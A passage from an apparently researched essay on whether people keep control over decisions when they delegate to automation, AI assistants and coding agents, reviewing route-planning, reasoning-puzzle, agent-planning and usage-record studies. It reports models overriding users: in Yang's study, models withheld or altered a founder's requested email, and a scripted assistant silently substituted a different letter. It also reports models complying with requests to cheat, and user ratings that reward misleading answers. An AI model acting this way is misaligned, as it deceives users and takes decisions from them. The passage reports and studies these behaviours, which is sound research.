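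- *Setting limits.* The pilot could also state the destination and the most turbulence and rain or other precipitation he would accept. The computer then found the shortest route within those limits.
- *Automatic suggestion.* The pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a route at the start of each case. It assumed that he wanted no turbulence, no precipitation and the original destination.

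Every pilot could therefore reject the computer's route and draw his own. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the route the computer proposed (or, in the sketching group, would have proposed). The numbers in brackets show how many worked out routes in more than one direction, such as north and south of the storm.

| Flight | Computer's proposal | Sketching | Setting limits | Automatic suggestion |
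|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Pass close to the north of the storm | 2 (4) | 9 (0) | 9 (0) |
| Oakland to Joliet | Go north, with the wind behind | 6 (8) | 9 (5) | 10 (4) |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Go east, between two severe storms | 1 (5) | 3 (3) | 4 (9) |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Go north, the shorter way | 5 (6) | 5 (5) | 7 (9) |

On the first flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of those who sketched their routes stayed farther from it than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues attributed this to how sketching works. Partway along the route, a pilot had to decide whether to turn south immediately or continue past the storm. He zoomed in to click on the next point and could then see that the early turn passed close to the forecast storm. Several pilots began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked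 at a finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine.

Both kinds of route were reasonable. The researchers hadn't expected the difference. They admitted that they had overlooked the forecast's uncertainty when they prepared the case, much as the pilots who received a finished route had.

On the second flight, four of the pilots who sketched their own routes went south, where the storm looked smaller, and flew into a headwind. Their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three pilots who sketched never looked at the map of the winds. Pilots generally want to save time and fuel, so the software served their aims better here than planning the route themselves did.

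Software that displays more facts but leaves out the recommendation may not help. The wind map was one click away, but some pilots couldn't read it properly. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that extra information on a display improved people's performance only when a recommendation came with it.

### The route between the storms

The researchers chose the third flight because the software would handle it badly. Thunderstorms were scattered across a large area, and the eastern route ran between two severe ones. Summer storms in Texas are changeable, so the two might have merged, which made a western route safer. The software did not account for the possibility of a merger because it treated the forecast as certain.

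One of the ten pilots who sketched chose the eastern route, as did three of those who set limits and four of those who saw it as an automatic suggestion. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, which here means four pilots against one. If the versions made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups), so the choices on this flight alone can't show that the suggestion misled anyone.

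The pilots' words and actions during planning are more informative. Nine of the ten who saw the suggestion also worked out a route in another direction, more than in either of the other groups, so they weren't accepting it blindly. One of them began by comparing the eastern route with the original one, before he had looked at the weather. He then sketched a western route, found moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, rejected it and chose the eastern route. In the interview afterwards, he said he would prefer to go west.

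Several pilots ruled out the western route because of a single fault and in effect fell back on the computer's route, which they hadn't examined as critically. None showed signs of considering that the storms on either side of the computer's route might grow. Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation, since these pilots did look for alternatives but judged them by a different standard than the computer's route.

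The pilot who sketched the eastern route did so without any suggestion, choosing one point at a time to avoid the nearest storm. He never compared the whole route with a western one, and he too said afterwards that west was clearly better. Another pilot in the sketching group went round the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required. Planning the route themselves made these two pilots busier, but it didn't make them check whether the whole route was good.

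### Whose standards did the software use?

The automatic suggestion depended on standards the pilots hadn't chosen. The computer searched for the shortest route with no forecast turbulence or precipitation. Pilots could relax those limits, but no setting let them ask for a route that stayed well clear of storms that might grow.

On the flight to San Antonio, the setting that sounds most cautious, accepting no turbulence, produced the eastern route, which ran between the two storms. Allowing light turbulence and light precipitation produced the western route. One pilot in the second group entered those light limits, looked at the western route and took it. Another asked for no turbulence or precipitation, but distrusted the eastern route he got and sketched a western one himself. Both kept control of their criteria, one by setting suitable limits and the other by noticing that the result didn't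 suit him.

The fourth flight best illustrates a choice between criteria. A single storm near Dallas was moving slowly north-east. Going north saved three minutes and about 2 per cent of the fuel, but it broke a common rule among pilots to pass a thunderstorm on the upwind side. A third of the pilots preferred the extra safety of the southern route. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right, and concluded that pilots need to be able to create their own alternatives even when the computer makes suggestions.

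Seven pilots with the automatic suggestion went north, compared with five in each of the other groups. The suggestion may have led two pilots to value fuel a little more relative to distance from the storm. But a difference of two pilots could easily be chance, and nobody had asked the pilots beforehand how they would weigh fuel against distance.

### The same test with dispatchers

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, which covers both the dispatchers and the pilots, concludes that a suggestion has a significant influence if it appears early, while people are still working out the problem. It affects how they understand the situation and how they compare the options. A poor suggestion can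 strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

The influence of suggestions is harder to attribute to chance with 57 professionals than with 30. But both groups used the same software on the same few flights, and the researchers picked one of those flights because they knew the software would fail on it, so the experiments don't show how often such failures happen in practice. If they are rare, an airline might save more fuel on ordinary days than it loses through an occasional bad route, though the saved fuel would hardly make up for an accident.

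Outside the laboratory, some dispatchers now plan routes with AI software that searches weather, traffic and other data faster than a person can, Karen Kwon reports in *Aerospace America*. In the San Antonio case, a better forecast would have helped, and so would software that allowed for errors in the forecast. The way pilots compared the routes is a separate problem, which could recur with any software that shows its own answer first.

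### Feeling in control of an automated system

The researchers didn't measure how much control the pilots felt they had. One pilot, who liked the software, said using it was "like delegating responsibility". He could have meant that he felt less in charge, or only that he had less to do.

In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues studied the feeling of control by having people supervise a simulated aircraft at different levels of automation. They asked people how much control they felt and had them estimate the time between an action and its result. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they have acted deliberately, so psychologists use the estimates as an indirect sign of how responsible people feel for the result. By both measures, people felt less in control as automation increased. The indirect measure is open to dispute, since believing that one event caused another may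 also make the interval seem shorter.

Automation doesn't always reduce people's feeling of control. When Wen and colleagues secretly helped students steer a dot, the students sometimes felt more in control than they did without the help. The results may differ because Berberian's participants knew that the machine had taken over some of their decisions, whereas nearly all of Wen's students were unaware of the help.

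The nuclear crews reported being less involved with more automation, but their measured performance after a failure didn't get detectably worse. Wickens and colleagues think the crews' ratings deserved more weight. The crews may have noticed a loss that the other measures didn't detect, or they may only have noticed that they were doing less. Similarly, a pilot who has compared three routes might feel fully in control of his choice even if he has properly examined only two.

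### Did the pilots' aims change?

In all these experiments, the researchers set the goal. The students had to keep the air in a capsule breathable, and the pilots had to get a plane to its destination. When they took over badly after a breakdown or followed wrong advice, they couldn't or didn't check or correct the work well enough, but they gave no sign of having stopped caring about the result.

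The pilot who took the eastern route and then said he preferred the western one had formal authority over the route, the skill to draw another and enough time to do it. His aims apparently did not change, because once he thought about the routes again he could say which one suited him better. But he failed to apply his own standards to the computer's route before choosing it. Unlike the woman who accepts 11 outings because she has no alternative, he had a better plan available and turned it down.

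The first flight is harder to interpret. The pilots who sketched wanted a wider margin from the storm, but they may have realised this only when they had to choose the next point. Those who received a finished route may have cared just as much about the margin but had no reason to think of it. If so, the software left their criteria unchanged but removed a step that would have reminded them of one. This is some evidence that doing the work helps people find out what they want. The second flight limits that claim, because drawing a route made pilots look closely at storms but didn't remind them of the wind.

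The remarks of one pilot who sketched a route to San Antonio also hint at how a drafted plan can leave out larger questions. He began by saying that he would rather have waited for the weather to clear, and later noted that he could land at Albuquerque, El Paso or Dallas if he had to. He was considering when to fly and where to land, while the automatic suggestion offered only another route to the original destination. One pilot's remarks don't show that sketching encourages such thoughts. But an experiment on aims would have to allow such choices, and in this one the plane had taken off two minutes earlier, so waiting was no longer possible.

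## Do people check and steer an AI that reasons for them?

The pilots who tested route-planning software knew a great deal about flying, and the software did only one job. An AI assistant will answer almost any question, including many its user couldn't answer alone, and usually adds a fluent explanation. Its user may therefore have much less to check the answer against than a pilot who can see the storm on a map.

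### An assistant that is secretly wrong

If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, then the ball costs 5 cents. Many people first think it costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Psychologists use puzzles like this, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first, to measure how readily people stop to think.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with such puzzles and a total of 1,372 people. In the first, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, while another 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. People typed in their own answers, so they could always ignore ChatGPT's.

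People opened the assistant for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong. The table shows the share of puzzles they solved, including those where they had the assistant but didn't open it.

| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
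| Third experiment, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by roughly 15 when the assistant was wrong. Access also made people more confident, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the assistant were not detectably less confident.

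In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, their accuracy was 33 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for people with unlimited time. Among those who used the assistant at least twice, time pressure lowered accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent when the assistant was right and from 20 to 12 per cent when it was wrong. People in a hurry could therefore gain a lot from a good assistant, but there was no clear sign that hurry made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

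In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without rewards or feedback. Even so, they did much worse when the assistant was wrong than when they worked alone. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which also showed people that the assistant made mistakes. Someone who asks an assistant to plan a holiday may not get such feedback for months.

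### How much of this is surrender?

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender". They reserve "cognitive offloading" for cases in which the person keeps reasoning about the problem. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer, they gave that answer as their own in 73 per cent of cases, which Shaw and Nave classified as surrender.

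This measure records what people answered, but not how much they thought about it. Some may have studied the explanation and found it convincing. Others would have made the same mistake alone, because the assistant gave the wrong answer that tempts most people. In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people opened the assistant for only 52.8 per cent of them. If having the assistant made no difference to the other puzzles, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations. People followed the wrong advice in about 80 of those 100, so most of those who followed it would probably have been wrong anyway. A loss of 27 is still serious, but the word "surrender" suggests a loss closer to 80.

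Following an assistant that is usually right is also sensible. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that AI can improve judgment in many settings and that the important thing is to know when it is doing the thinking. The quality of the advice mattered more for people who trusted AI more, and less for those who enjoy hard thinking or did well on a short intelligence test. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise found that, among the traits it measured, a dislike of effortful thinking was most clearly linked with being persuaded.

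*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the distinction between offloading and surrender to explain why students retained less mathematics after using generative AI but not after using calculators. But people also accept a calculator's answers uncritically, as many students did with a rigged calculator in LaCour and colleagues' study. The larger change is that an AI assistant can take over more of the problem than a calculator can, such as solving the whole bat-and-ball puzzle rather than just its arithmetic.

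### Saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) point out that Shaw and Nave recorded only whether people were right or wrong, not whether they declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues' five experiments, with 3,132 people, come closest to an independent replication of Shaw and Nave's work, although they used different questions and a different AI system.

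The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose these details because the AI system almost always got them wrong. People could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. In the first experiment, they did so for 36 per cent of questions without AI and 6 per cent when they could ask it for advice. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

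In three further experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for a blank. In one, which reminded people of the payments before every question, people declined to answer 41 per cent of questions without AI and 8 per cent with it. The payments made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but the gap between those with AI and those without remained. The gap was about as large when the advice appeared without anyone asking.

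Under these payments, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent, so someone who thinks an assistant is usually right has a good reason to answer. People's mistake was to think the advice was much better than it was. Some must also have given up correct answers of their own in favour of the advice, because when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5 per cent of questions correctly without AI and only 9.2 per cent with it.

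The questions were an extreme case, and three more capable models often answered most of them correctly, so the experiments can't show how often an assistant misleads people in everyday use. But they suggest that a ready answer can keep people from noticing that they don't know something. For example, a woman booking a cottage has a reason to ring her uncle if she isn't sure he can still manage stairs, but she may book it without asking him if an assistant tells her that most people his age can.

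Both sets of experiments give evidence about checking, which is one part of control, but neither tested whether people keep control of their aims. The researchers chose the questions, each of which had a right answer, and participants presumably wanted to find it throughout. An assistant's holiday recommendation is harder to check, because it can be right for one person and wrong for another.

### Editing the plan and approving the steps

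People who direct an AI agent do more than accept or reject an answer. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, including buying euros, paying off a credit card, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each step into an action, such as a payment.

The researchers let some people edit the agent's plan and made others use it unchanged. During execution, some people had to approve each action and could correct it, while others watched the agent work alone. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could intervene during execution did so at least once.

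| Share of tasks with a correct result | Agent executes alone | User approves or corrects each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan used unchanged | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these averages differed reliably. They combine opposite effects on different tasks, because editing a sound plan could not improve it but could make it worse. One task was to set an alarm for weekday mornings and move Thursday's to the evening. The agent's own plan was correct, and it succeeded 95 per cent of the time when it worked alone. When people could edit the plan but not intervene afterwards, its success rate fell to 75 per cent.

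The plan for buying euros put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. Only 10 to 13 per cent of people who could edit the plan got the right result. However, people had learned this technical rule in a short tutorial, so missing the fault is weak evidence of how well they understood what they wanted.

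The trip to Japan is more relevant to goals. The request named places to visit, and the plan was sound, but during execution the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the right result only 3 to 6 per cent of the time when it executed the plan alone. Having people approve each action raised that to 22 or 23 per cent, but more than three-quarters of the supervised trips still went wrong, even though people could have compared the itinerary with the request.

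He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Most trusted the flawed plans as well as the sound ones. Editing the plans didn't make people better at telling which were flawed. Taking part in both stages was also more mentally demanding. The scoring was a little harsh, because it counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The credit card plan was imperfect, yet the agent working from it alone succeeded 78 per cent of the time.

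The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already dated when the study appeared, and agents in late 2026 make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these. As plans improve, users have fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to make a good plan worse. The best time to involve people probably still depends on where the agent is likely to go wrong. In the study, approving each action helped with the trip because the agent's mistake was in an action, but it couldn't fix the currency purchase because that mistake was in the plan.

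### When the user changes her mind

The participants in that study never had a reason to change their goal. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) examined what happens when someone works towards one goal with an AI assistant and then asks it to help with the opposite goal.

In a fictional scenario, 360 people managed a $10,000 investment in a young company. They chose their three best reasons for supporting it and wrote to other potential investors with an assistant's help. Sixteen days later in the story, the main investor withdrew $6,000. All 360 then chose to pull out completely and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. Its replies followed one of six randomly assigned scripts. In one, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without saying that it had changed the request.

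| What the assistant did | Sent the cancellation | Sent a suspension instead | Said afterwards that they wanted to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 43% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 57% |
| Questioned the decision | 55% | 0% | 57% |
| Questioned it, citing their own main reason for investing | 47% | 0% | 65% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier work | 60% | 0% | 60% |
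| Wrote a suspension without mentioning the change | 12% | 75% | 70% |

Many people sent nothing when the assistant questioned or resisted their decision, although they could get the cancellation letter by repeating their request. When the assistant substituted a different letter, three-quarters of people sent it, even though they could read the full text and ask for changes. On average, people given the different letter did not think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than people given the right letter did.

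The last column makes it doubtful that 75 per cent of people lost control of their decision. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend, and only 11 still wanted to cancel. The 34 may have read the letter and liked the idea, or they may have changed their stated aim to match it. Yang asked about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

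People were also only weakly committed to cancelling from the start. Even when the assistant did exactly what they asked, 43 per cent said afterwards that they would rather suspend. Everyone had made the same choice about an imaginary investment, and people who had spent weeks thinking about leaving a real one would probably read the letter more carefully. The clearest evidence of lost control comes from the 11 people, 18 per cent of their group, who sent a letter that contradicted their stated aim.

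Open resistance looks less worrying because people could see it, and an assistant that asks "Are you sure?" gives them a chance to think again. But open resistance also kept some people from acting. Even asking permission to give advice reduced the share who sent a letter from 88 to 61 per cent, so a system that checks every change of direction could make changing direction harder.

Yang also tested whether real models behave like the scripts. In one scenario, six models that were available in 2026 each spent ten turns helping a company founder prepare to sell shares to the public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of the 90 responses carried out that decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that paused or delayed the sale. Yang designed the scenario to create a conflict, and the founder gave no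 new reason for the decision, so these figures aren't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Models released since then may behave differently.

An assistant that holds to an earlier instruction can be doing what the user wants. Yang found a public post by a programmer who wanted to learn and had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Like Ulysses, the programmer had asked for this resistance in advance. The investors in the experiment hadn't asked for it, and their most recent instruction was the only one they had given about how to leave.

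### How vague instructions affect honesty

An instruction can also leave out how to reach a goal. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. People reported the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

In the first experiment, 597 people reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do so in one of three ways, chosen at random. In the second, which had 801 people, those with a machine could still report the rolls themselves, so the figures for machines cover only those who used one. The results of the two experiments were similar enough to describe with the same approximate percentages.

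| Who reported, and how | Honest |
|---|---|
| People reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| People wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2" | 75% |
| People chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | 50% |
| People set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of lying. Someone who reports a two as a six knows she is lying, as does someone who writes a rule that turns twos into sixes, but someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say what the machine should do. Even writing rules made people less honest, however, which the researchers hadn't expected.

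These results could mean that vague delegation changes which aims people act on. Participants got the dial at random, so the groups should have had similar attitudes to money and honesty, yet they behaved very differently. Alternatively, people may have wanted the extra cents all along, and the dial let them pursue that aim without feeling like liars.

In the second experiment, about half of the participants used the machine, whichever way they had to instruct it. The researchers had predicted that more would use it when it came with a dial or training examples, as we would expect if people mainly wanted a way to cheat comfortably. So people don't seem to have sought out these vaguer methods as cover, although some may not have realised in advance how convenient they would be.

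People seem to have kept the same goal, earning money, but given less weight to one of their criteria, honesty. Reporting each roll forces people to think about honesty ten times, whereas the dial presents profit and accuracy as two settings to balance. The dial's design may also have exaggerated the effect. Only one of its seven positions was for complete accuracy, so someone who set it at random would have chosen that position about 14 per cent of the time. To find out whether people got what they wanted, researchers could show them the machine's false reports and let them correct any before payment.

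People usually instruct AI agents in words. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for a machine to report the rolls. The writers judged that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the figure for people who wrote rules. Independent readers put it at 40 per cent. There was no evidence that people asked machines for more cheating than humans. The danger therefore seems to come more from being able to give a machine a goal without saying what it may do to reach it than from dealing with a machine. Written requests can also be vague, as when someone tells an agent to get her the biggest refund it can.

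The study also compared how humans and machines responded to such requests. Many of the human agents refused to cheat fully, although they would have earned more by obeying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of these requests and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. Compliance fell most when the instructions ended by explicitly forbidding false reports. Much newer models have since overtaken all four, so these percentages describe older AI. But an agent that refuses, whether human or machine, makes the person who gave the instruction reconsider it.

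### Goals written by an AI

An assistant can also write a person's goals for them. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 American adults who hadn't yet made New Year's resolutions wrote at least 100 words about their past year. About half then wrote three personal goals. The others retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, so that both groups did some typing.

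The AI's goals scored much higher than the goals people wrote themselves on the usual checklist, which asks whether goals are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. The AI's goals averaged 4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for people's own. But people felt more positive about their own goals.

| | Wrote their own goals | Received the AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the goals were theirs (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
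| Felt committed to them (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Thought they reflected what they truly wanted (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Reported acting on at least two of the three within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

(The last row covers the 332 people who answered the second survey.)

People who wrote their own goals also remembered them better two weeks later. The loss of ownership was larger among people with little general confidence in their abilities, who may be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

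Chi and colleagues conclude that AI authorship weakens motivation by making goals feel less like one's own. Their statistics fit this, but the groups' goals probably differed in content as well as authorship. The questions about the past year didn't mention goals, so GPT-5.2 had to guess what each person wanted. People who wrote their own goals could choose something they already meant to do, such as seeing more of an uncle. People who received the AI's goals also couldn't change them or ask for others, though they could with an ordinary assistant.

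If the AI guessed wrong, ignoring its goals was a way of staying in control. These people did not adopt the AI's goals without noticing, whereas people who wrote with slanted assistants often adopted the assistant's opinions that way. One likely reason is that they received three finished goals, which they could recognise as someone else's work, while the writing assistants supplied parts of sentences people were already writing. People may therefore find it easier to keep their own views separate from a complete proposal than from one that arrives in fragments, but no experiment here compared the two directly.

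AI can also help people work out their own goals. Chi and colleagues describe an experiment by Schimpf and colleagues in which chatbots offered guidance, suggestions and feedback. People produced better goals with this help but were no more committed to them. In another experiment by the same team, people who discussed their career goals with an AI coach had made more progress after two weeks than people without any support, but no more than people who answered similar questions in a written questionnaire. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from thinking about the questions.

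## What do records of AI agents in use show?

In most experiments with AI assistants, people worked briefly on tasks that researchers had chosen. Company records, surveys and incident reports cover people's own work over months, but nobody can rerun that work without the AI for comparison. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model could fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, do research online, analyse scientific data and create a website.

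### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. By default it asks users to approve each action, but they can turn these requests off. Anthropic, which makes the agent, analysed millions of interactions for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

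Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. A turn is the work Claude Code does before it stops or the user stops it. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. If interruptions were spread at random, new users would interrupt roughly one in five four-turn sessions, and experienced users nearly one in three.

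Anthropic explains the two increases as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because people who approve 50 small changes in a row may have stopped reading them, and then they have formal authority but little real authority. If the woman has to approve every train, room and museum ticket on the tour of Italy, she may be too tired to notice a booking that matters. She might do better to let the agent reserve rooms she can cancel and then read the whole itinerary that evening.

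But she might also switch off the questions and never read the itinerary, and the interruption figures don't rule this out. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that interruptions rose only slightly. Some of that rise may come from a change in how people object. A new user can refuse an action when the agent asks, which apparently doesn't count as an interruption. Once she has switched the questions off, she has to interrupt to object. Total objections could therefore have fallen while interruptions rose.

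The experienced users were also unusual. Anthropic published the results in February 2026 and included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People whose early sessions went badly may have given up long before reaching 750.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. These were the most common reasons:

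| Why users interrupted | Share | Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
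| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Few interruptions changed the requirements, but people can also change them in their next message, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The agent's own stops matter more for control of goals. In almost half of them, it asked the user to choose an approach or explain what they wanted. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions give users some control even if they aren't watching closely. But the agent also determines which choices they hear about, and Anthropic admits that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

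As Anthropic's staff supervised Claude Code less, their results did not get worse. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and a better model would produce the same figures whether people were focusing on the right things or had stopped watching. To tell these apart, researchers could plant mistakes in the agent's work, as LaCour and colleagues did with calculators, and count how many each group of users catches.

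Programmers can also test software before they release it, but people can't test a holiday before they take it. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models for many kinds of work. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, but complex tasks also leave more for the agent to decide.

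Some products now use another program to do part of the checking. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has an automated reviewer for actions that need judgment. The reviewer blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and the agent can often find another way without asking the user. Only about 7 per cent of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all. This spares users many pointless questions, but they depend on the reviewer to pick out the ones they would have wanted to answer.

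### Who decides what to build?

A user who approves no individual actions may still have made all the important decisions at the start. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks more directly at who makes which decisions, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

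This supports the view that people can hand over most of the steps and keep most of the planning. It is weaker evidence that they keep the goal, because the averages count all planning decisions equally. Deciding whether a program should store customers' addresses could count as much as deciding what to call its front page. The classifier also used only the transcript, so its list might have left out decisions that nobody mentioned. For example, the agent's code would determine how long customers wait for a page to load even if nobody had discussed it.

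Agents took about 12 actions per instruction from people who seemed to know their subject well, compared with five per instruction from novices. Between 28 and 33 per cent of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15 per cent of novices' sessions. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

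So people can delegate more and still get what they want. But the classifier judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it, so its ratings partly reflect how well people steered. The results are good evidence that steering and success are linked, but they don't show that knowing the subject makes people steer well.

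### Conversations that may displace a person's own judgment

People also ask Anthropic's chatbot about their marriages, careers and quarrels, and the answers can affect what they want as well as how they get it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

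Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, doesn't count unless the person needs it for one of these things. It would count if someone who values a forest submitted an AI-drafted public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment failed to express her position. She could have written a faithful comment herself, but the one she submitted would work against her aim.

Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model removed conversations in which it was hardly an issue, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from none to severe. For values, "severe" means that the user systematically hands over moral judgment. For actions, it means that she hands over many decisions in different areas of her life. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

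| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. When Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

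Many of the people counted in these rates may not have been harmed. The researchers compare them to a patient who relies on her doctor, which is harmful only if the doctor doesn't act in what she considers her best interest. They therefore looked for signs of actual harm. About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. In one group of roughly 50 cases, people had sent messages to partners, former partners or relatives after the AI drafted the messages or coached them on what to write. Many expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

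Regret is an imperfect sign of lost control, since people also regret messages that said what they meant but got a cold reply. A user saying "It wasn't me" is better evidence, because it concerns the message rather than the reply. The true rates could also be much higher, because the researchers could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. They found no case of distorted value judgments, but someone whose values had shifted might not notice, just as most people who wrote with slanted assistants didn't.

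Users generally didn't resist the AI in these conversations. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got higher approval than average. Approval was below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Training models on such ratings could therefore reward behaviour that misleads people. Moderate or severe potential also became more common among the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether this reflects a change in the AI, its users or which conversations users chose to rate.

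### What goes wrong, according to users

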